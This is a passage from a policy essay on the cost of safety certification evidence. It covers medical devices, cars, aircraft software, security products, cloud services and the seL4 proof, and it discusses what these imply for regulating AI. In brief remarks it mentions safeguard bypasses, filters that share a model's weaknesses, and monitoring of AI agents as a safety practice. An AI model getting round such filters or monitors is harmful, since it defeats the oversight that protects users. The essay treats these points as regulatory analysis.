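A predetermined change control plan lets a device maker make future changes without applying to the FDA again. The maker describes the changes in its original application, and the FDA must approve the plan. For example, the maker of software that finds tumours in lung scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. It could commit to testing every version on the same set of scans and releasing only versions that miss no more tumours than the original. The maker still pays for each test, but it doesn't have to pay for a new application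 or wait for a new review.

In the EU, a significant update can require a new conformity assessment. Freyer and colleagues report that the cost and paperwork often lead makers to sell a fixed version of their AI model. A fixed model can lose accuracy as patients and medical practice change, so the cost of proving an update safe can leave patients with a worse product. The EU's AI Act already allows change plans, and the proposed reform would add them to the device rules.

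These plans cover only changes that a maker can predict and the regulator allows, so they don't suit a system that keeps learning from new data in ways nobody specified. Easier approval of changes may also carry risks. Makers can modify a device that has premarket approval by filing a supplement, and *Higher recall risk for PMA-approved devices with supplements, study suggests* (Schmitt, 2023) reports that supplements were associated with about a 30% higher risk of recall. The supplements may not cause the recalls, because makers may modify their most widely used devices most often, and wider use reveals more faults.

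Makers of AI medical devices in the EU may also have to prove similar things under two laws, the device rules and the AI Act. They can combine the assessments but still have to meet both sets of requirements. The Digital Omnibus allows the Commission to limit the AI Act's requirements where the device rules give equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify how, and the savings depend on what it decides.

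### What transfers to AI models

Device regulation is a better guide to products built on AI models than to frontier models themselves. Hiring software, for example, has a fixed purpose, and its maker can count its mistakes. A change plan could work well for the 50-person firm in the previous section. The firm would agree on a fairness test and a pass mark in advance, then repeat the test whenever its supplier updated the model.

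Frontier models are less suited to this approach because each one may be able to do things no earlier model could. A developer might show that a new model is as safe as its predecessor on every existing test, but those tests may not cover its new abilities. Comparing each model only with the last would also allow something like predicate creep, with small increases in risk adding up to a large one.

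Rogers's results also provide only weak support for lighter review of frontier models. Cheaper evidence did little measurable harm for established devices whose failures engineers already understood, but testers are still discovering how frontier models fail. Legal liability may not compensate for lighter review. In Rogers's study, the safety gains were concentrated among larger firms, which have more to lose in court. A catastrophe caused by AI could cost more than even a large developer could pay, which would weaken its incentive to prevent one.

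Device makers' spending suggests that frontier developers could afford much more evidence than they are usually asked for. The $75 million for premarket approval is 15 times the $5 million estimated earlier for a frontier model with a year of outside evaluation, and most of the companies surveyed were small. But the $75 million includes general running costs, and spending as much on AI wouldn't necessarily buy evidence of the same quality. Device makers can run a trial and count how many patients recover. For the worst AI risks, developers can count smaller failures, such as successful attempts to get round a safeguard, but they have no record of how often these lead to a catastrophe.

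## What certification costs in cars, aircraft software and computer security

The FDA's three device classes are a rough form of assurance level, a grade that sets how much evidence a component needs based on the harm its failure could cause. Carmakers and aircraft makers grade individual functions and programs the same way, so a car's steering software needs far more evidence than its seat heater software. Computer security also has levels, but they can simply reflect how much confidence the buyer wants.

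### Integrity levels in cars

ISO 26262, an international standard first published in 2011, covers the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers score each way a function could fail on three scales: how badly the failure could injure someone (up to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous (up to 4), and how hard it would be for the driver to avoid harm (up to 3). A look-up table in the standard converts these scores to an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, and the result is the same as adding them. A total of 10 gives level D, the highest, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

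Power steering that could turn the wheels by itself on a motorway scores 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 3 for controllability. The total is 10, so it is level D. If an equally severe and uncontrollable failure were dangerous only in a situation drivers seldom meet, exposure would score 2, the total would be 8 and the function would be level B.

A higher level calls for more thorough testing of the code, more checking by people outside the development team, and stricter limits on random hardware faults. At level D, dangerous faults must occur less than once in 100 million hours of operation. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would need about 300 million hours without a failure, which is one car running for 34,000 years, so they calculate the rate from the known failure rates of the components instead. Software doesn't wear out at a known rate, so the standard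 relies on how carefully engineers wrote, reviewed and tested it.

A carmaker can reduce the burden by splitting a function between independent components. For example, a level D steering function could have a main controller and a separate monitor that cuts power to the motor when the two disagree. If either can prevent the accident alone, the carmaker may develop both to level B, or one to C and the other to A. It then has to show that no single fault, such as a failed power supply, can disable both. The combined system still has to pass its final tests at level D, and the limit on hardware faults doesn't change.

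Splitting a function therefore replaces some evidence cost with implementation cost. The carmaker pays for a second component in every car but has less to prove about each component. AI developers do something similar when they put a separate filter between a model and its users. The argument for a split fails if the same trick can work on both parts, which is quite possible if the developer built the filter from the model it is meant to check.

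It is hard to say how much each ISO 26262 safety level adds to the cost of a car's software, because the standard doesn't require a certificate from an outside body and carmakers rarely publish what they spend on safety evidence. Most of the cost multipliers people quote come from companies that sell testing tools or advice.

### The cars that Europe's cybersecurity rule removed

UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to protect vehicles against hacking. A carmaker needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management system, and then approval for each type of vehicle. The EU applied the rule to new types of car from July 2022 and to all new cars from July 2024, including models that had been on sale for years.

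Engineers had developed older designs without such a management system, so for types approved before July 2024, the regulation let a carmaker show instead that it had adequately considered cybersecurity during development. The carmaker had to find evidence for decisions its engineers had made long before anyone asked for it, and change the car if those decisions had been poor.

Several carmakers stopped selling older models in the EU. Volkswagen dropped the up!, a small city car, and the Transporter 6.1 van. Porsche dropped the petrol Macan and most versions of the 718 Boxster and Cayman. It kept selling them elsewhere, so it evidently still thought they were worth building. Volkswagen's brand chief, Thomas Schäfer, said the up! would have needed an entirely new electronic architecture, which would have been too expensive.

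Schäfer's reason is mostly an implementation cost, because Volkswagen would have had to redesign the car even if the audit had been cheaper. The withdrawals are therefore weak evidence about the cost of paperwork, although news reports often blame certification for them.

The up! and Macan cases are better evidence of what happens when a fixed cost falls on a product near the end of its life. The up! went on sale in 2011 and the Macan in 2014. Suppose an upgrade and its approval cost €50 million. Spread over 500,000 future sales, that is €100 a car, but over 20,000 sales it is €2,500, which could easily exceed the profit on a city car. Device makers gave a similar reason for withdrawing products used for rare conditions. A rule that required new tests of every AI model still in use could likewise lead developers to retire old models early, even if they were no more dangerous than new ones.

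### Aircraft software and DO-178C

DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, is the usual way to show regulators that aircraft software is fit to fly. It sets objectives, such as checking that every requirement has a test, and the number that apply depends on how much harm a failure could cause.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | Required test coverage of the code |
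|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |

Level E software, whose failure has no effect on safety, has no objectives to meet. The largest step is from D to C, which adds 36 objectives. Going from C to A adds only nine, but six times as many objectives must be checked by someone other than the author, so much of the extra money at the top levels pays for these checks.

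Test coverage requirements also get stricter. For example, a simplified rule might let an engine's thrust reverser deploy only if the aircraft's weight is on its wheels and either the wheels are spinning or the crew has pressed an override. Each of these three conditions can be true or false, which gives eight combinations. The strictest standard, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition can change the result on its own, and four tests are enough to show this.

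| Test | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Override pressed | Reverser may deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the weight, tests 1 and 3 only in the spinning, and tests 3 and 4 only in the override. Statement coverage, the level C standard, requires the tests to run every line of code, which test 1 alone could do. Decision coverage, for level B, requires the tests to produce both a yes and a no, so tests 1 and 2 would be enough. If a programmer had forgotten the override, the code would still pass both of those tests, and only test 4 would reveal the mistake.

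The number of tests grows slowly with the number of conditions in a rule. A rule with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024. Much of the expense is in explaining why tests miss some of the code. Engineers have to derive their tests from the written requirements, and when those tests leave code unexercised, the engineers must find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

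Measured data on this cost are scarce. Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MC/DC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite Software*, added tests to meet the strictest standard on software that controlled a satellite's orientation. The extra work took about 40% of total testing time and found important errors that functional tests had missed. If testing were half the cost of development, the extra work would be about a fifth of the total. But this was one small program, and its developers didn't have to satisfy an aviation regulator.

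Consultants commonly say that meeting all of DO-178C adds 25% to 40% to the cost of ordinary development, and much more on a company's first project. These figures are rules of thumb from people who sell training and advice, usually given without a sample or a method. They also depend heavily on what counts as ordinary development. A company that already writes requirements and reviews its code will spend much less to meet the standard than one that does neither.

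The company seeking approval pays for certification. In the United States, aircraft manufacturers often pay the reviewers too, because the Federal Aviation Administration delegates many of its checks to engineers the manufacturers employ. This makes reviews quicker and saves public money, but it creates the same conflict of interest as when an AI developer pays its own auditor.

### Common Criteria for security products

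The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and operating systems. They define seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means that a laboratory has examined more evidence, not that the product has more security features.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, reviewed the American scheme in *Information Assurance* (2006). It explained that the vendor chooses an accredited laboratory and negotiates a price, which depends on the laboratory, the evaluation level and how much of the product is tested. Laboratories told GAO that vendors needed about six months on average to write the required documents before testing could start. Two engineers each earning $100,000 a year would cost a vendor $100,000 over those six months, before laboratory fees.

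Vendors and laboratories disagreed about how long an evaluation took. Vendors counted from deciding to have one to receiving a certificate. Laboratories counted from signing the contract to finishing the tests, which left out most of the preparation. An official figure based on the laboratories' dates would therefore miss much of the delay that matters to vendors. Delay also affected buyers. Ten of the 18 federal agencies that had bought evaluated products said the approved list didn't contain the latest versions.

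The programme's managers estimated that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average, and one laboratory had found flaws in the documents of all 90 products it evaluated. Six of the seven vendors that GAO visited said that evaluation had improved how they developed software. But nobody had measured whether evaluated products were safer in use. The laboratories had records of the flaws they found, but non-disclosure agreements with vendors kept the programme from collecting those records.

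A certificate also covered only what the vendor had claimed. If the laboratory found a flaw in a security feature, the vendor could remove the feature from the evaluation and leave the flaw in the product. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University and a prominent critic, told Route Fifty (*Under attack*, 2007) that evaluation was no worse than other inspections but "not cost-effective".

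Staffing also limited the programme, as it limits AI audits. In the 2005 fiscal year, the programme lost about ten of the people who check laboratories' work, and replacements took one to two years to train. The number of products under evaluation had grown from about 20 in 2002 to 142.

Laboratories in the American scheme now test products against security requirements written for each type of technology, according to NIAP (2023), the partnership that runs the scheme. This should leave vendors less freedom to choose easy requirements. Participating countries also recognize each other's evaluations, so vendors don't have to repeat them abroad. The number of participating countries rose from 22 in 2006 to 31 in 2023.

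### FedRAMP for cloud services

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the American government's security check for cloud services. It has three main levels (low, moderate and high), based on how much harm a security failure could do to an agency or the public. The provider hires an outside assessor, and a federal agency reviews the results. Other agencies can then rely on that review, so the government pays for most of the work only once.

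GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) asked 13 providers what authorisation had cost them between 2020 and 2022. Eight gave estimates, which ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and averaged about $1.55 million. The agencies that sponsored providers mostly reported costs between $69,000 and $400,000 for each service, though a few reported as little as $12,000 and one reported $706,000.

The providers' figures don't all measure the same thing. One provider put its cost at $367,000, which covered only the outside assessor. A small business reported $3 million, which also covered its own staff, contractors and changes to its systems. Four of the eight left out labour and contractors. The $367,000 is almost entirely the cost of producing evidence, while the $3 million includes the cost of making the service more secure, so comparing them is a poor way to judge which company was more efficient.

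The agencies' range is also less informative than it looks, because two averages account for 43 of the 59 services it covers. The Department of Veterans Affairs used an average of $380,000 for all 27 of its services, and the Department of Health and Human Services used $69,000 for 16 of its own. The agencies hadn't tracked actual spending because the White House budget office had never told them which costs to record.

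Some providers said they had to write entirely new security documents to fit FedRAMP's templates, and some ran a second copy of tools they already used for commercial customers. Others struggled to find a sponsor because agencies that wanted their services preferred to let another agency pay for the first review. Shared evidence saves money overall, but each buyer does best by waiting for someone else to commission it.

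FedRAMP has changed a great deal since GAO collected its figures. In May 2024, it abolished the joint board that had approved some services for the whole government, and in July the budget office issued a new policy. The House Committee on Oversight and Accountability (2024) complained in a letter to the agency in charge that, during the transition, FedRAMP had paused applications already before the board, leaving providers uncertain indefinitely and still paying for monitoring. In March 2025, FedRAMP launched a redesign called 20x, which replaces much of the written description with automated checks, and its first pilot let providers apply without a sponsor.

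GAO's figures therefore cover the old system and may be too high for the new one. They are also a poor baseline for measuring any savings. David Hinchman, who directed the GAO review, told MeriTalk (2024) that agencies needed consistent data on what authorisation would cost and that the lack of it would hold back adoption.

### What it cost to prove seL4 correct

Testing checks a program on only some of its possible inputs, whereas formal verification proves mathematically that the program meets its specification on all of them, with a computer checking each step of the proof. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system. Its developers finished the main proof in 2009 and later published what it had cost.

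Klein and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Proving it correct took 20.5, including nine spent on reusable tools and methods. They put the total cost at $362 per line of code and estimate that a similar kernel would take eight person-years, or $127 per line.

| | Person-years | Cost per line of code |
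|---|---|---|
| Writing seL4, without the proof | 2.2 | About $35 |
| Writing seL4 and proving it correct | 22.7 | $362 |
| Estimate for a similar new kernel, with proof | 8 | $127 |
| Conventional certification at EAL6 | Not stated | $1,000 (rule of thumb) |

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, calculates that, at $1,000 a line, the conventional process would have cost about $8.7 million for seL4. The actual project cost about $3.1 million for the same number of lines. Klein and colleagues also correct their own 2009 paper, which gave the rule as $10,000 a line because of a typing error. Quoting that figure overstates the cost of the conventional process tenfold and makes the proof look better than it should.

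The comparison favours seL4 for other reasons too. The $1,000 is industry folklore, and seL4's own developers made the comparison. A proof is also only part of what certification covers. According to the seL4 project's website, the Common Criteria require formal methods only from EAL6, and only down to the design, so seL4's proof goes further than the standard there. But the standard has five other classes of evidence, including tests and a vulnerability assessment, and the $362 doesn't pay for a laboratory to examine them.

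Much of the work also improved the kernel, so the 20.5 person-years should not all be counted as effort spent convincing other people. Testing and early use had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof uncovered another 144, some of which could have let an attacker in.

Every change to the code can break the proof. Small optimisations that took a day to write needed two or three days to verify. One change to how programs reply to each other altered less than 5% of the code, but re-verifying the code took about a person-year because the change undermined assumptions used throughout the proof. A company that releases a substantially new product every few months would have to repeat this kind of work for each release.

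Size is the other limit because, as Heiser (2026) writes in *seL4*, the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. A specification ten times as long takes about a hundred times the work unless engineers can divide it into separate parts. Heiser, one of seL4's creators, thinks the expense makes sense only for software that many products can share. The Chinese carmaker NIO, for instance, has used seL4 in its cars since 2024. The original $3.1 million would be about $3 per car if spread over a million cars.

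Some of the later work has taken much less effort. A talk at seL4's summit (2025) reported that the share of supported Arm platforms with a verified version had risen from 13% to 90% in a year, and that one new platform had needed no extra proof work. Other extensions have taken longer. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the proofs, finished proving in August 2026 that seL4 keeps programs' information confidential on 64-bit Arm processors, more than two years after it had proved the kernel's basic correctness there. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, a public body, funded that work, and any company can use the resulting evidence.

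### Whether AI has lowered the price of proof

AI systems can now write proofs on a scale that people couldn't. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe AI agents at Google DeepMind that wrote about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof about the code behind the Signal messaging app. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

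These projects are strong evidence that proofs need far less expert labour than they used to, but they don't yet completely verify large products. The Signal proof covered a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026). Proving that a library has certain security properties is also a smaller task than proving that it meets its full specification.

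The closest available figure for what AI would cost on a job the size of seL4 is an extrapolation. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*, count about 70,000 statements to prove in seL4, or 140,000 including those that its developers later revised. At $12.60 each, the average for one existing AI system on several benchmarks, the model fees would come to between $0.9 million and $1.8 million. That is no lower than the cost of human work, since the six person-years of proof that Klein and colleagues expected for a similar kernel would cost about $830,000 at the original project's rates, although those wages are more than a decade old.

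Proofs may cost far less when AI agents write them. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), agents turned a written mathematical proof into about 2,000 lines for Isabelle, the proof-checking program that seL4 uses, for $140 in model fees, or seven cents a line. The original seL4 proof ran to 200,000 lines, which would cost about $14,000 at that rate. But the agents had a finished proof to work from, and the $140 excludes the time a person spent correcting them.

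The two methods give prices that differ by a factor of more than 60, so neither is reliable. Xu and colleagues' calculation also assumes that the AI can prove every statement. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* proved at most 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4, and the rest are probably the hardest. But prices are falling quickly. Xu and colleagues' own system solved every problem in a set of competition mathematics for an average of 17 cents each, and it cost between a fifth and a half as much as a rival system from Amazon on problems that both could solve.

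AI has probably already made proofs cheaper to write for small, well-specified programs. A saving is also likely for something as demanding as seL4, but no one has measured it.

### The costs side by side

The table lists these figures alongside those for the most expensive kind of medical device approval. Each share is the cost of the evidence and the work tied to it, as a proportion of the developer's total spending to produce the finished product.

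| Field | Cost | Share of development cost | Time | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, premarket approval | $75 million on FDA-linked stages | 80% (industry survey) | 54 months from first contact | Maker |
| Cars, ISO 26262 | No reliable figure | Unknown | Alongside development | Carmaker and suppliers |
| Cars, UN Regulation 155 | No reliable figure | Unknown | Company certificate lasts up to three years | Carmaker |
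| Aircraft software, DO-178C | 25–40% on top of ordinary development | 20–29% (consultants' rule of thumb) | Alongside development | Company seeking approval |
| Common Criteria, 2006 | Negotiated with the laboratory | Unknown | About six months of documents before testing | Vendor; government for the final check |
| FedRAMP, 2020–2022 | $300,000–3.7 million for the provider; mostly $69,000–400,000 for the agency | Unknown | Varies; some providers reported long delays | Provider and sponsoring agency |
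| seL4, original proof | About $327 a line | 90% (developers' records and estimates) | About four years, including development | Mainly an Australian research centre with public funding |
| seL4, similar new kernel | About $96 a line | 75% (developers' forecast) | Six person-years of proof | Whoever commissions it |

The shares range from a fifth to nine-tenths, and stricter rules explain only part of the difference. The medical figure includes rent and salaries for the whole period. The seL4 figure is high partly because the program was short and took only two person-years to write. Every known share is still well above the earlier estimate for a frontier model, which was 5% of a $100 million training run.

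### The need for a written specification

All these methods compare a product with a written description of what it should do. An aircraft engineer traces each line of code to a requirement, a security laboratory tests a firewall against a list of claims, and a proof shows that a kernel matches its specification. If the description is wrong, the product can be dangerous even when the evidence that it matches is flawless.

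On Boeing's 737 MAX, a program called MCAS pushed the nose down when a single faulty sensor reported that the nose was too high, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The software did what its specification required, but Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond quickly and had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. More tests of the code against its requirements wouldn't have corrected that assumption.

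Formal proofs have the same limit. Heiser writes that nobody can prove that a specification has every property people expect of it, because those expectations are informal. Even the proof that seL4 keeps information confidential doesn't cover secrets that leak through the timing of its operations. As proofs get cheaper, the specification also becomes a larger part of the cost. The Signal proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that are assumed to be correct. If an expert paid $150 an hour could review 100 lines an hour, one careful reading would cost $39,000, and the expert could still miss something that nobody had thought to write down.

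No such document exists for a trained AI model. Developers write down how they want the model to behave, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine what it does, and engineers can't trace any one of them to a requirement. The code that runs the model is short and makes few decisions, so an ordinary conversation could exercise nearly all of it. The model could therefore score well on the strictest aviation coverage standard with almost no evidence about whether it would help someone make a weapon.

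No one can yet state the most important requirements precisely enough to prove that a model meets them. Whether a model satisfies "Never give meaningful help in making a pathogen" depends on what the user already knows and does next, so no formula over the model's inputs and outputs captures the requirement. Regulators have begun to ask for different evidence for machine learning systems. For instance, the EU's aviation safety agency has drafted guidance that covers the training data and the conditions in which a model will operate.

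These methods suit the software around a model much better than the model itself. A developer can specify exactly which files an AI agent may read, which computers it may contact and who may copy the model's weights, and then prove that the code enforces those limits. Such a proof would not test the model's own behaviour, but the enforced limits could reduce the damage if the model behaved badly.

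## How evidence costs can change which practices are chosen

Some safety practices are much easier to prove than others. If developers get credit only for what they can prove, they may choose less effective practices because the evidence for them costs less. Economists have studied similar problems for decades, usually involving employees.

### A model with three practices

Each safety practice has an implementation cost *c*, an evidence cost *e*, and an amount *r* by which it actually reduces risk. A developer that wants as much safety as possible for its money ranks practices by *r/c*. If a developer instead wants only credit, such as a regulator's approval or a customer's contract, and only proven practices earn it, the developer ranks them by *r/(c + e)*.

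The numbers in this example are invented.

| Practice | *c* | *e* | *r* | *r/c* | *r/(c + e)* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety procedures | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, with a standard test | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1.7 | 1.25 |
| Monitoring AI agents in real use | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

With a budget of 8 and no demand for evidence, the developer can afford all three practices, which together cost 7 and reduce risk by 16. If only proven practices earn credit, monitoring costs 9 with its proof and no longer fits the budget. The developer chooses procedures and refusal training, which together cost 6 and reduce risk by 7. The remaining 2 isn't enough to add monitoring, even without proof. The developer has dropped monitoring, its most effective practice, even though it works as well as before.

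If monitoring's evidence cost fell from 6 to 3, the developer could afford both procedures and monitoring, which would together cost 8 and reduce risk by 11. Even a small saving can change which practices the developer chooses, because in this example it must adopt each practice in full or not at all.

| Evidence cost of monitoring | Practices chosen | Total cost | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
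| 6 | Procedures and refusal training | 6 | 7 |
| 4 or 5 | Monitoring | 7 or 8 | 9 |
| 2 or 3 | Procedures and monitoring | 7 or 8 | 11 |
| 0 or 1 | Refusal training and monitoring | 7 or 8 | 14 |

Evidence costs can change the ranking only if the ratio of the cost of proving a practice works to the cost of carrying it out differs between practices. If that ratio were the same for every practice, however high, both formulas would rank the practices in the same order, and the developer could afford fewer of them. In the example, proving that monitoring works costs twice as much as the monitoring itself, while proving that refusal training works costs only a third as much as the training.

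Real evidence costs probably differ in this direction. A refusal test can be an ordinary benchmark, but testing OpenAI's internal monitoring took two outside researchers three weeks. Google DeepMind acknowledges in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that some actions that reduce risk are hard to justify in a safety case. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly treats a task as economically unverifiable when checking the result costs more than anyone will pay. But a practice that is hard to prove effective isn't necessarily a good one. If monitoring didn't reduce risk at all, the demand for evidence would keep the developer from wasting 3 on it.

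The example also assumes that unproven practices earn no credit. If they earned a fifth of the credit for proven ones, the developer would do best to prove only refusal training and carry out the other two practices without proof. That would cost 8, earn slightly more credit (7.2 instead of 7) and reduce risk by the full 16. But a dishonest developer could claim the same partial credit for monitoring it never did.

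That possibility is the main argument for demanding evidence. Requiring a developer to prove its practices raises its risk reduction from 0 to 7 if it would otherwise do nothing. In a group where some developers would have adopted all three practices anyway and the rest none, the requirement reduces total risk only if more than 56% would have adopted none. Halving monitoring's evidence cost lowers that threshold to 31%, so the requirement can reduce total risk even when more of the developers would have adopted all three practices anyway.

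### Holmstrom and Milgrom on tasks that are hard to measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can't measure them all equally well. One example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expect this to make teachers spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. The pay scheme affects how teachers divide their time as well as how hard they work.

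In the simplest version of the model, the employer can measure one task exactly and the other not at all. The best reward for the measured task is then its value minus the value of the other work it displaces. Suppose that an hour of test preparation and an hour of creative teaching are each worth $40 to a school, and that each extra hour of test preparation displaces half an hour of creative teaching. The best bonus for test preparation is then $20 an hour. If creative teaching were worth $100 an hour, the best bonus would be minus $10, so the school should discourage test preparation.

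The result reverses if the two tasks help each other. If an hour of test preparation led the teacher to do an extra half-hour of creative teaching, and both were worth $40 an hour, the best bonus would be $60. So whether rewarding measurable safety work does harm depends on what it displaces. A frontier developer can easily afford the evidence costs estimated earlier, but if the engineers who build its monitors also have to write documents for an auditor, evidence and safety work compete for the same people's time. The two help each other when engineers can also use a log they keep for the auditor to find what to fix.

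Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract sometimes has no bonus. In their example, a home renovation is worthless unless the builder attends to details that the owner can't measure. A bonus for finishing on time would lead the builder to neglect those details, so the owner should pay a fixed price. This result depends on their assumption that people do some work willingly without a bonus. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a regulator that stopped rewarding measurable safety work. In the three-practice example, this would free a conscientious developer to adopt monitoring, but a developer that cared only about credit would go back to doing nothing.

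Developers' own motives also affect the size of the distortion. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) models an employer hiring a manager who cares more than the employer does about hard-to-measure work. The employer can then reward measurable work strongly, because the manager will protect the rest anyway. An AI company could do something similar by appointing a head of safety who would fund monitoring even if it earned no credit. The three-practice example leaves out such people, so it probably overstates the distortion at companies that give them real power.

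### Burnat and Davidson's model of proxy compliance

An AI regulator often relies on penalties, and it can impose them only when it has evidence. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, built a model of this situation with an AI vendor, a business customer and a regulator. Events happen in three steps:

1. The vendor chooses how easy its system is to inspect, called auditability, and how much to do to reduce harm, called mitigation.
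2. The customer buys the system if its auditability meets a fixed minimum, and then decides how closely to monitor it. By this time the customer has built its work around the system, so switching to another vendor would be expensive.
3. The system either causes harm or doesn't. If it does, and auditability and monitoring have produced usable evidence, the vendor faces a penalty and the customer can recover part of its loss.

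The customer monitors because evidence helps it recover losses, but high switching costs weaken its bargaining position. The model divides the share of a loss that evidence lets the customer recover by one plus the switching cost, so a switching cost of 1 halves the share and a switching cost of 9 reduces it to a tenth. The customer therefore monitors less as switching costs rise.

The vendor anticipates this. Auditability above the minimum wins no extra sales, costs money and makes a penalty more likely, so the vendor provides only the minimum. It increases mitigation until a little more would cost as much as it saves in expected penalties. When the regulator is unlikely to get evidence, those savings are small, so the vendor does little mitigation. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance: the vendor meets the visible requirement but does less to reduce harm than would be best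 for society.

In Burnat and Davidson's numerical example, the chance of harm is 60% without any mitigation, and each 0.1 of mitigation lowers it by ten percentage points. Auditability is on a scale from 0 to 1, with a minimum of 0.2. Mitigation is cheap enough that eliminating the harm completely would be best for society. The first three rows of the table use their settings, and the last two are calculated from the same equations.

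| Setting | Switching cost | Strength of independent audits | Monitoring | Mitigation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High switching cost, no independent audits | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Low switching cost, no independent audits | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Low switching cost, strong independent audits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |
| High switching cost, weaker independent audits | 9 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |
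| High switching cost, minimum auditability raised to 0.5 | 9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 19% |

Lowering the switching cost reduces the chance of harm by about 27%. Independent audits alone are enough to eliminate the harm, although Burnat and Davidson describe the third setting as a combined reform. An audit strength of about 0.42 eliminates the harm at any switching cost, because the customer has nothing to monitor when a system causes no harm.

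Raising the minimum auditability from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the chance of harm by almost half, more than cheaper switching does. More demanding evidence requirements therefore make products safer in this model, the opposite of what happens in the three-practice example. This is partly because greater auditability makes harm easier to detect, and partly because the vendor has no fixed budget, so spending on auditability takes nothing away from mitigation. Burnat and Davidson explain why a visible requirement may achieve too little. The three-practice example shows how one could be worse than having no requirement, but it applies only when evidence and safety work compete for scarce money or staff.

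Larger penalties would also work. In the first setting, penalties about 3.3 times as high would eliminate the harm without any independent audits, provided the regulator put the same effort into inspections, which it may not. Suppose cutting a corner saves a company $1 million. A $10 million fine makes this unprofitable if the regulator inspects 10% of the time, but a $20 million fine requires only 5%. A regulator with a tight budget might respond to the higher fine by inspecting half as often, and companies would be no more careful than before.

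Another questionable assumption in the model is that the customer can see how much mitigation the vendor has done but ignores it when deciding whether to buy. A bank or hospital that refused to buy dangerous systems would give the vendor a reason to reduce harm even without a regulator. The definition of proxy compliance is also very broad. Because the vendor always stops at the minimum auditability, any mitigation below the ideal counts as proxy compliance, even 0.59 when the ideal is 0.60.

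Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that the model has only one vendor and one period, so it leaves out competition and reputation. It also assumes that everyone knows how risky the system is before any mitigation, although in practice developers pay for evaluations partly to find out. They chose the numbers to illustrate the model and didn't estimate them from data, so the table can't predict how much any real policy would reduce harm.

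Results differ in models that change who does the safety work and how well rules are enforced. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) assumes perfect enforcement and finds that safety rules for downstream products never reduce investment in safety, though very strict ones may stop firms from using an AI model at all. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a weak rule that applies only to the downstream firm can make the final product less safe. This happens because of how the upstream and downstream firms respond to each other, not because of the cost of evidence. So if a product became less safe after a new rule, that wouldn't by itself prove that evidence costs were the cause.

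### Evidence that arises as a by-product

The distortion should disappear if carrying out a practice automatically produces the evidence that it works. For instance, monitoring an AI agent creates logs of what the agent did and what the monitor caught. If a regulator accepted those logs as proof, the cost of producing evidence for monitoring could fall close to zero, and the developer in the example would choose monitoring.

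Logs are less useful when the system changes. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) describes "audit blind spots", situations that a new system encounters often but that rarely appear in the logs of an older system or of the people who did the job before. If an agent that used to sort invoices starts paying them, its old logs contain almost nothing about payments. The paper proposes directing a limited number of extra tests at those gaps, which costs less than testing everything again but more than using the logs alone.

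Revealing evidence can also hurt a developer competitively, even if the evidence cost nothing to produce. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that discovers a dangerous capability in its AI. A public warning helps others defend themselves, but it can reveal to a rival how far the laboratory has progressed and lead the rival to invest sooner. In the model, more advanced laboratories have more to lose from this, so they withhold warnings more often. This is a theoretical result, but Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's assessment of its AI research.

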